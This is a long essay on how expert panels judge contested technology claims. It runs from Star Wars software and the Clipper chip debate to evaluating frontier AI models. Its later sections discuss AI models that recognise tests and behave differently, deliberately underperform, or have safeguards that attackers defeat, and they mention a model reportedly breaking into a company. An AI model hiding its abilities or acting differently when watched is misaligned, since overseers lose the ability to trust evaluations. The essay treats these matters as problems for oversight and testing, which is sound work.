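In 1985 SDIO, the Pentagon office in charge of the Star Wars programme, recruited nine scientists to advise it on the computers that would manage a battle. It offered them $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). One of them was David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria who had spent more than eight years on programs for military aircraft. He resigned on 28 June and sent SDIO eight short essays explaining why. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he wrote that his reasons were not political and that he had never before objected to defence research.

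Parnas started from a difference between software and most other engineering. In an ordinary electrical circuit, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so an engineer can test a few values and trust the mathematics for those in between. A program jumps between separate states, and one different digit can send it down another path. Computer chips also have an enormous number of states, but they consist of many copies of a few small circuits, which engineers can test exhaustively. Software has little such repetition. Programmers make it reliable by testing it in realistic conditions and repairing it in use. In Vietnam, programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the army's computers.

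The programmers of a missile defence would have to guess what Soviet warheads and decoys looked like, and the Soviet Union could change them on the day of the attack. The attack might also destroy part of the computer network, and nobody could predict which part. No one could test the system realistically beforehand, and the war would end before anyone could correct a mistake. The software might still work the first time, but Parnas concluded that Americans would never be able to believe "with any confidence" that they had succeeded.

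### The Eastport group's answer

The other panel members, who called themselves the Eastport Study Group, disagreed. They included computer scientists from Princeton, Berkeley and Caltech, two scientific officers from the Office of Naval Research and a retired Air Force general. The panel met for 17 days that summer and discussed only unclassified information. The group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that technology of the next several years could produce the software, provided SDIO changed the design of the whole system.

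They agreed with Parnas more than the headlines suggested, accepting that software was running into "relatively inflexible limits" of complexity and reliability. They also complained that SDIO's contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an accessory that would account for less than 5 per cent of the total cost.

They proposed dividing the defence into groups of satellites that could fight largely on their own. Two groups would sometimes fire at the same missile, but the panel estimated that the tight coordination needed to prevent this would improve performance by only about 20 per cent. Loosely connected groups would be easier to program, and testers could judge the whole system from tests of its parts. The panel compared this with how planners judge offensive missiles. Nobody has fired the whole arsenal at once, but if a missile hits its target in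 16 of 20 tests, planners expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to hit in a war.

This inference, like the probabilities in the reactor studies, holds only if failures are independent. If each of 100 groups has an 80 per cent chance of working and they fail independently, about 80 will work. But if they all run the same program, a new kind of decoy could defeat every group at once, and the chance of that could be as high as one in five. Testing the parts also requires realistic targets, which Parnas said nobody could supply. The panel proposed running huge numbers of simulated battles, but somebody would have to decide what the simulated Soviet forces did.

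Gordon (1985) reports in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* that Parnas told a congressional hearing in December that his criticism also applied to decentralised designs, and that Danny Cohen, who had led the panel, disputed this. Neither persuaded the other, partly because they had different goals in mind. Parnas judged the software by Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete. The Eastport group did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect and thought a useful defence need only leave Soviet planners unsure of success. A system much too unreliable to meet Reagan's goal could still do that.

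### Computer scientists take sides

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), founded in 1981 by computer scientists worried about nuclear war, brought the argument to a wider audience. Its members read military planning documents and pointed out what computers could not be trusted to do. In 1985 it held a debate at MIT on whether Star Wars' computing requirements could be met. Bowyer (2002) later made teaching material out of Parnas's argument that the software could not be made trustworthy and the opposing argument by Charles Seitz, a Caltech member of the Eastport group.

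CPSR's members were arguing against their profession's financial interests, since Star Wars would have paid for a great deal of computing research. That counts in their favour. But they had organised around a political concern, which made it easy for opponents to discount their technical arguments. In a July 1985 letter, for example, John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, wrote that the critics were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI (McCarthy, 1985). Some computer scientists did combine political and technical arguments. Thompson, Lawler and colleagues (1985), in *Statement on Star Wars*, refused to work on the programme and called it "deeply misguided, dangerous, and enormously expensive".

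McCarthy (1985) also objected on technical grounds, writing in a draft, *Computing for SDI*, that no law of computer science prevents people from proving mathematically that even the most complex programs are correct. This is true, but it doesn't answer Parnas. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and the specification for a missile defence would have to describe decoys that no American had seen. Parnas had also pointed out that, with the methods of the time, the mathematical description of a program was often harder to understand than the program itself.

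The closest thing to an outside verdict came from the Office of Technology Assessment, which did technical research for Congress. After almost two years of study, the office published *SDI* (1988), which described a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure without giving a number. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* put this more strongly, reporting that the office had concluded the defence would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the country needed it. The article also reported the office's conclusion that nobody was likely to produce the software in the foreseeable future.

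Supporters gave the same answer as the Eastport group. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* accused critics of assuming a single program in a central computer, when the work could be spread over many small computers in orbit and on the ground.

### Why the physicists carried more authority

The historian Rebecca Slayton compared physicists and computing experts in her book *Arguments that Count* (2013). Ronald Miller, a retired Pentagon missile specialist, summarised the book in an APS newsletter. According to his summary, the physicists and engineers who advised the US government underestimated the software problem, or failed to notice it, for most of the fifty years after the Second World War. They concentrated on radars and missiles because they could assess them.

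In *Speaking as scientists*, Slayton finds that the physicists reached a measure of consensus and that the computing experts never got as close to it. Her explanation is that physicists had agreed mathematical rules for judging technology that did not exist yet. They reduced a weapon to a simple, idealised system that had to obey natural laws, and in *Disciplining Technopolitics* she calls the results "disciplined projections". Anyone who accepted the formula for a laser's brightness could calculate how far the lasers of 1987 fell short, whatever they thought of Reagan. Computing experts had to reason about complicated systems full of faults, and they often appealed to common sense. They argued, for example, that ordinary computers crash, so people should not expect a far more complex one to work perfectly on its first use.

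Such disputes are hard to settle partly because of the nature of software. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, Slayton uses the software engineer Fred Brooks's term "arbitrary complexity" to describe the problem. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, but a program has to fit whatever machines, procedures and institutions people connect it to, and these keep changing. Programmers therefore have no general formula for how complex a system can become before it is too unreliable to use.

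This explains a good deal, but the contrast was less sharp than it sounds. The physicists had numbers, but critics still alleged hundredfold errors, and the APS group's most quoted figure, that at least ten years of research were needed, was a judgement. Slayton found that both professions were divided over missile defence, as Cimbala (2014) notes in a review of the book. The programmers also had an audience. Parnas's resignation put the software problem on the front page of the New York Times, according to R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?*, and an agency of Congress reached a similar conclusion three years later.

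The programmers could also have quantified part of their case. By the same arithmetic as for the reactors' clean record, testers need about 300 realistic trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system works at least 99 times out of 100. They could not have run even one such trial of a full-scale missile defence. This calculation shows how little testing could prove, but not how likely the defence was to fail. Nobody could estimate a program's reliability from its design, as a physicist could estimate a laser's performance.

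### Lessons from the Patriot

The Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and short-range missiles, later partly tested Parnas's argument. Slayton recounts that it hit all six of its targets on the test range, though a system that works only 61 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of doing that. George Lewis and Theodore Postol estimate that in the 1991 Gulf War the Patriot failed in at least 28 of 29 attempts to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles. Bad luck cannot explain so large a difference. The Scuds broke up and corkscrewed as they fell, which the test targets had not done.

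Software caused one failure of the Patriot missile system. Its designers had expected crews to run the system for a few hours at a time. In Saudi Arabia it stayed on for days, and a timing error that nobody had seen in short runs kept growing. On 25 February 1991 the system failed to intercept a Scud, which struck a barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 Americans. Corrected software arrived the next day.

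In 2003 a newer version shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three people. According to the Army, it also stopped all nine missiles heading for places it was defending. This is roughly what Parnas would have predicted. Combat exposed faults that tests had missed, and engineers could then correct them. There would be no such chance to correct a defence against an all-out nuclear attack. Miller doubted that this objection still applied to missile defence in general, because the United States now has many systems for smaller threats that it can test and use repeatedly.

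The Patriot was much easier to judge than Star Wars because it had been built, so investigators could count its misses and trace at least one to a particular error. Parnas had no finished program to examine, and Star Wars supporters could answer each criticism by proposing a different design. Claims about an AI model that people can run are similarly easier to judge than claims about one that a company hopes to build in two years, though a model's behaviour in tests may be as poor a guide to its behaviour in use as the Patriot's was.

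### The ACM's map of the encryption dispute

In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed the chip around a secret algorithm. The government would keep copies of the keys so that police and other officials with legal authority could listen in. Critics saw the chip as a step towards mass surveillance, while supporters feared that without it, criminals and foreign governments would become impossible to monitor.

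Within days Barbara Simons, who chaired the ACM's US policy committee (USACM), had the idea of an expert panel. The ACM and the National Science Foundation paid for it. Stephen Kent, a security specialist at the technology company Bolt Beranek and Newman, chaired it, and the mathematician Susan Landau did most of the writing. The other eight members included Clinton Brooks, who organised the NSA's technical support for the Clipper plan; the head of the Justice Department's computer crime unit; Whitfield Diffie, who had helped invent the public-key methods behind much of modern encryption; and a lawyer from a privacy group. The panel took ten months, according to ACM (1994), and its report used only unclassified sources.

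In *Codes, Keys and Conflicts*, Landau, Kent and colleagues (1994) described the dispute but did not try to settle it. The panel stated that it had "not come to conclusions" about the Clipper plan or about where public cryptography should go. It explained how encryption works, gave separate accounts of what the police, the intelligence agencies and private citizens needed, and listed questions for policymakers. According to the panel, people disagreed about consequences, such as how much harm criminals would do if the police could not read their messages and how much business US companies would lose to export controls. They disagreed even more about values, above all how much privacy to give up for protection against crime and terrorism.

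The original, more ambitious aim was to analyse how effective the Clipper plan and the export controls were, according to the National Science Foundation's grant record, reproduced on Grantome. A panel that included both an organiser of the plan and a privacy lawyer was unlikely to agree on a verdict. Having both their names on it made the panel's description of the facts more credible, but the panel did not say whether the plan would work.

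On the day the panel's report came out, USACM (1994) issued a separate press release that called the study balanced and urged the White House to withdraw Clipper, saying that communications security was too important to leave to "secret processes and classified algorithms". The APS Council had made a similar mistake in 1987 when it published its views on SDI a day after the beam weapons study. USACM kept its statement out of the panel's report, but it had also convened the panel and reviewed the draft. Brooks's name was therefore on a report whose sponsor was publicly asking the government to drop his agency's project.

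Three weeks later, Vice President Al Gore told Representative Maria Cantwell in a letter that the government would limit Clipper to voice communications. McCandlish (1994), in *White House retreats on Clipper*, reported that the House was about to debate Cantwell's bill on encryption exports. That bill explains the timing of Gore's letter better than the ACM report does.

### The National Academies' encryption report

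Congress had meanwhile passed a law in November 1993 requiring the Secretary of Defense to commission a bigger study from the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the national academies. The Secretary also had to make the NSA cooperate fully. The Defense and Commerce Departments paid for the study. According to the preface to its report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), Kenneth Dam, a law professor at the University of Chicago, led a committee whose sixteen members included a retired NSA official, a former attorney general, business executives and Martin Hellman, Diffie's co-inventor. No one with a direct and substantial financial stake in the outcome could serve.

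Thirteen committee members had full security clearance and received secret briefings. They agreed that the secret details mattered to day-to-day decisions, such as how to treat a particular country, but were "not particularly relevant" to the general direction of policy. The committee therefore published no secret version or annex. It admitted that it could not tell whether an agency had held something back. But several members knew the agencies from earlier secret work and heard nothing that conflicted with that experience, and the agencies had good reason to present their best evidence. As with the APS beam weapons group, officials could not plausibly claim that secret evidence would have changed the committee's mind. The ACM panel could not rebut such a claim, because it relied only on open sources.

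The committee did make recommendations, which the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, summarised with approval in *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996). According to CDT, the committee said that the existing policy was not working, that export restrictions were hurting the domestic market, and that users and the market should drive the development of encryption. These are partly judgements about what matters most, which cryptographers have no special authority to make. That is a good reason to include lawyers, executives and former officials on such a committee, though a panel asked only whether a code was breakable would have had less need of them. The members reached a consensus after 23 days of full meetings. They named the ACM report as one of three earlier studies they had built on, which is the clearest effect of the ACM's work.

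The Clinton administration did not accept the advice at first. According to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*, it responded with new proposals for users to deposit their keys with the FBI or approved third parties. In January 2000, more than three years after the report, it removed most restrictions on exporting encryption. The committee had recommended moving in this direction, but software companies had wanted the same thing for years and would have kept pressing for it without the report.

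## Which claims about frontier AI could an outside panel test?

An outside panel could run the disputed model, but how much that would settle depends on the claim. People who call a model too dangerous to release may mean that it can do something harmful today, that it would help someone who wants to do harm, that it misbehaves when it isn't being monitored, or that its safeguards fail. Some are instead talking about later models or the odds of a catastrophe.

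| Claim | Evidence that would come closest to settling it | What would remain a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do now | Results on tasks that the panel chooses | Whether the tasks resemble the work that matters |
| How much it helps a person do harm | A randomised trial with and without the model | Whether the volunteers resemble real attackers |
| How it behaves unsupervised | Records of real use, and tests that the model cannot recognise | Whether bad behaviour is absent or hidden |
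| Whether safeguards hold | Attacks by skilled testers | How hard real attackers would try |
| What future models will do | None until the date arrives | How far past trends and past forecasts are a guide |
| How probable a catastrophe is | No direct test | The assumptions that join the other claims together |

### What a model can and cannot do

One good demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a form that lets a computer check every step, so a panel could simply run the checker. The panel would need the company's records to find out how many attempts had failed first and how much staff had helped.

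Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder, because a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. A model may also pass every test they have. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 completed some that no public model had completed in METR's tests, and METR concluded that it could not set a limit without writing more hard tasks. It still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that opinion rested partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. A scientific society might be able to help, since its members could write hard problems based on their unpublished work.

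Readers can also mistake a narrow test for a broad one. In September, METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, mainly to judge whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR said it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with the company's risk thresholds. It also did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably does what its developers intend.

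### Why test scores can mislead

Many capability claims rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers put each question to each model six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

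The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but got all 16 answers right in only about 86 per cent of families. Small gaps between models on single tries became large on this measure of consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

Which figure matters depends on the claim. A business that wants a model to process invoices unattended needs consistency, but a hacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, was right on 69 per cent of single tries. It got all 16 answers right in only 19 per cent of families, but at least one right in 99 per cent, almost as often as the best model.

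Errors also cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers 2.2 per cent of the time. If those errors had been spread at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in 0.978¹⁶, or 70 per cent, of families. It actually did so in 92 per cent, because most of its errors fell on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Testers therefore learn little by repeating a question to such a model.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these scores don't measure how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. People also did less well than the benchmark's name suggests. Human volunteers got 91 per cent of the original questions in the final set right, and each volunteer answered a question only once.

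Test settings also affect scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35 per cent for consistency when the researchers limited its reasoning and 68 per cent when they allowed the most. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points because it refused some harmless questions or the company's filters blocked them. A panel testing for dangerous abilities would therefore have to rule out limited reasoning and refusals as causes of a low score.

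Scoring rules can also hide differences between models. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) describes a programming test that let models repair their mistakes and keep most of the marks. Average scores differed by less than a point, but the success rate of first attempts at one step, building a software container, rose from 19 to 75 per cent between two generations of models.

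### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Even a reliable score is weak evidence of how much a model would help a person. To measure that, a panel needs an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Biology is the most important case, because companies and governments fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and models already do well on written biology tests.

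*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, run in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 77 people could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the volunteers worked without instruction on tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

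Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The interval is wide because so few people succeeded, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

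Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial expecting success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need at least 500 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a larger share of participants reaching each of 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This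 analysis deserves less weight than one planned in advance, but it is fairer to say that the trial found a modest benefit, possibly none, than to say that it found no effect.

The trial did not include trained biologists, who can spot model mistakes that the volunteers often missed and can ask better questions. In the DNA task, the models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials, and the AI group ordered the right materials no more often than the internet group. The researchers also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some tasks. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, particularly as models improve.

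### Anthropic's thresholds

Companies must make decisions about models much newer than those in that trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare expertise needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

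In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the company's evidence, from an exercise in which people worked on research scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often exaggerated how new its ideas were.

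None of this contradicts Hong and colleagues, since Anthropic tested a model more than a year newer on harder work. The evidence also differs, because the graders and participants were guessing how people would have done without the model, whereas the trial had a group that worked without one. Such guesses can be poor. During the trial, volunteers without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

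Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each major model, agreed with the decision on CB-2 but wanted to know what numbers would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A panel could address the first complaint by specifying before testing which results would cross the threshold. It could also add a comparison group of experts working without the model, and keep the graders from knowing which teams had used it. Anthropic published no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5.1, so even an outside review of the company's existing data would be new.

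Time is a serious obstacle. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, while the volunteers in the biology trial needed eight weeks in the laboratory and the results appeared six months later. A panel would have to keep repeating the trial, or find quicker tests whose scores reliably track what people achieve in the laboratory.

Even after a panel measured an effect, people could disagree about whether it crossed a threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. He thought the company should have declared that it had crossed one of its thresholds for autonomous AI, and the company disagreed. They could disagree about this even if both accepted the estimate of 1.9.

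### Testing a model's hacking ability

Claims about hacking are easier to test than claims about biology. A panel can copy a typical company's network onto isolated computers, have a model attack it, and see whether the model gets in. The test needs no volunteers, and the panel can repeat it as soon as a new model is available. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho 2026) compiled the public evidence then available on an early version of Mythos.

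OpenAI's decision to slow Astra's release shows that the company took its own results seriously, but outsiders cannot check those results from the decision alone. The Hugging Face hack is more persuasive. If an unreleased model was responsible, as Mills reported, a model has broken into a real company, and no laboratory test could demonstrate that ability as convincingly. But a single incident is weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere.

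Test results depend heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose a model gets into a network once in every 100 tries on average. Testers who stop after ten tries have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success, and might well report that the model cannot do it. An attacker who makes 300 tries has a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once. Real defenders might notice and block the attacker long before then, so the panel would also have to test against a monitored network.

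Even then, the panel would know only what the model could do to that network. The harm to society depends on how quickly everyone else repairs their software, and defenders can use the same models to find the weak points first. Anthropic's release policy reflects this by giving the general public Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and letting approved organisations use the same underlying model with fewer restrictions as Mythos 5.2. Whether such a policy favours defenders overall depends on institutions as much as on the model.

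### Models that recognise tests

AI models may behave differently when they detect a test, which makes claims about their unsupervised behaviour unusually hard to check. Laser weapons in the 1980s did not pose this problem, because a laser's brightness does not depend on whether anyone is measuring it.

Anthropic looks for bad behaviour by putting models in simulated situations and reviewing the transcripts with tools that give some indication of a model's internal states. A separate model then scores how far awareness of being tested affected the tested model's behaviour. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports scores that high in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per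 cent for Opus 5.

These figures depend on a judge's reading of internal signals that researchers only partly understand. They are still a reason for caution, because high scores by definition mark cases where awareness of the test made a difference. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of that difference. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or might take a risk because it thinks the situation isn't real.

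A panel could measure part of the effect by giving a model the same task in two versions, one that is obviously a test and one that looks like ordinary work. If the model cheats in 1 per cent of the first and 5 per cent of the second, the obvious test understates the rate of cheating fivefold. If the two rates are the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Records of real use would be better evidence, but the companies hold them, and they cover only situations that have already arisen.

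### What clean tests can prove

Suppose that a safeguard fails with probability p each time someone tests it. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, the highest failure rate they cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

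p ≈ 3/n

A safeguard that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail once in 1,000 uses. At that rate, in a model handling a million risky requests a day, it would fail a thousand times daily. To support a claim that the safeguard fails only once in a million uses, testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent. The 3,000 tests might consist of 100 different requests, each repeated 30 times. If the model nearly always treats the same request in the same way, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, the tests provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones, and the failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

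Companies usually have more than one safeguard, which can help a great deal. If the model refuses harmful requests and a separate monitor also blocks them, and each has passed 3,000 clean tests, multiplying the limits on their failure rates gives one failure in a million. But this assumes that the safeguards fail independently, an assumption that also caused trouble in the reactor studies. A cleverly disguised request may well get past both.

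Attackers do not choose their requests at random. They search for one that works, and others can then copy it, so a failure rate over ordinary requests is weak evidence of how well safeguards resist attack. A panel could instead report how long skilled testers took to defeat the safeguards, what they knew beforehand and how much computing power they used. If the testers failed, the panel could conclude only that this much effort had not been enough.

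Panels should also check which kind of error a company is reporting. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that, based on the company's own tests, Fable 5 would switch to a weaker model about 85 per cent less often after biology questions. This was good news for doctors and students whose harmless questions had triggered the switch. Anyone judging the risk would also want to know how many dangerous requests got past the old filter and how many get past the new one.

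### What forecasts can add

Tests of today's models cannot show what the models of 2030 will do, but a panel could collect forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done on a large scale. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction).

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of human professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If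 that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The experts' two answers together imply roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and a 40 per cent chance by 2050, although nobody asked them for these probabilities directly. A headline that gives only the year 2050 omits the chance of an earlier date. A government could reasonably prepare for a 20 per cent chance of something so disruptive, even if most experts expect it later.

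Short-range forecasts are more useful for judging the forecasters. The institute asked about the longest software tasks that the best model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Nearly all the progress expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks, though part of the jump probably came from METR catching up with a model that already existed.

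Forecasters have also overestimated how much AI helps people. Before the biology trial, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high, and the large benefit they expected from AI did not appear. But the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that AI had already crossed a threshold relevant to epidemics that most experts had not expected it to reach until 2030. These errors suggest that experts underestimate how fast models improve on tests and overestimate how much that improvement helps untrained people, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

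In the same 2025 study, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. These estimates are informed opinions about a quantity nobody has measured. A panel can use them to identify where specialists disagree and which experiment might change their minds, but it should not report them as findings.

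The wording of questions also matters. In its question about general intelligence, the institute asked people to predict what other panellists would later agree on, which can differ from what they themselves expect. The Forecasting Research Institute publicly revised an earlier report after a critic showed that it had mishandled a question of this type. A scientific society that published forecasts would need to be equally willing to correct its mistakes in public.

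### The probability of a catastrophe

A claim about catastrophe has to rest on a chain of other claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out such a chain for the danger that the company's own models might act against people's interests. One claim in the chain is that the models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive flaw of this kind that nobody has noticed.

Anthropic gives four reasons for this, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It says two of these make a hidden flaw "unlikely" and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely", so its conclusion is stronger than any one of the reasons. Several pieces of moderate evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are largely independent, but the case is less convincing if the same weakness affects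 more than one of them. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine both its tests of the current models and its confidence in the earlier ones.

A panel could examine this reasoning without running experiments. It could ask what probability each phrase stands for, and how much confidence would remain if one of the four reasons proved worthless. METR (2026) did similar work in May, when it reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report on AI research. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

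How much risk is acceptable is a separate question. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis, that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk and society's representatives should decide how much to tolerate. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit comparable to the everyday risks people already accept, about 100 deaths a year for every million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no such public decision exists for AI, and that companies and AI safety organisations have set their own standards instead. CB-2 is one such standard, since Anthropic defined the threshold, revised it in August 2026 and decides whether its own models have reached it.

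Starr's division of labour is a good rule for a panel, but hard to follow completely. The rival reactor studies of the 1980s showed that experts also have to decide how cautious to be where data are missing, and an AI panel would have far more missing data. It could publish a separate estimate for each reasonable set of assumptions, so that officials could see how much of the answer came from the evidence and how much from the panel's caution.

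## What access to models and company records would a panel need?

A panel could run only some of these tests with an ordinary chatbot subscription. The rest would require model versions that companies don't sell and records that they don't publish.

### From public use to company files

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal states and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them all the internal signals. A panel might also need company files and conversations with staff.

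| Access | What a panel could learn | What could still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | What a customer can get the model to do | Refusals that look like inability |
| Version with fewer safeguards | What the model could do for someone who defeats the safeguards | A model that holds back |
| Written reasoning | Why the model failed or misbehaved | Reasoning that doesn't reflect the real cause |
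| Permission to retrain | Whether the model has hidden abilities | Too little time or skill to train it well |
| Weights and internal signals | Whether recognising a test changes its behaviour | Immature methods for reading the signals |
| Unreleased models | Whether claims about the newest systems are true | A newer version a few weeks later |
| Incident logs | What models did outside planned tests | Incidents that nobody detected |
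| Staff interviews | How the company ran its tests, and which records exist | Staff who are mistaken or guarded |

Companies can make a "helpful-only" version of a model, which doesn't refuse requests, and can switch off the separate filters that block dangerous ones. A panel testing for dangerous abilities needs the helpful-only version with the filters off, so that refusals and blocked requests don't lower the scores.

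A model's written reasoning can help explain why it failed a test. If a model fails to break into a test network, its reasoning might show that it misunderstood the software, or that it found a way in and decided not to use it. Only the misunderstanding would be evidence that the model lacks the ability. Customers often see just a summary of this reasoning, so a panel should ask for the original.

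If a model may be deliberately underperforming, evaluators can also train it briefly on a few dozen correct solutions and test it again on new problems. If its score jumps, it probably had the ability already, because so few examples are unlikely to have taught it. Permission to retrain the model would also let a panel measure how little training a thief would need to remove the safeguards from a stolen copy.

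A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Researchers with white-box access can look for internal signals that appear when a model recognises a test, weaken them and repeat the test. If the model then cheats more often, the original test understated the problem. The panel wouldn't need its own copy of the weights for this, because the company could run the panel's code on the company's machines.

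Company files are often more useful than the model itself. For a 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. One of the documents was a draft critique of the report by Anthropic's stress-testing team. Such documents are valuable because staff wrote them for colleagues, before an outside reviewer asked a question. Interviews are weaker evidence, but a panel can use them to learn which documents to request.

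### Why companies refuse

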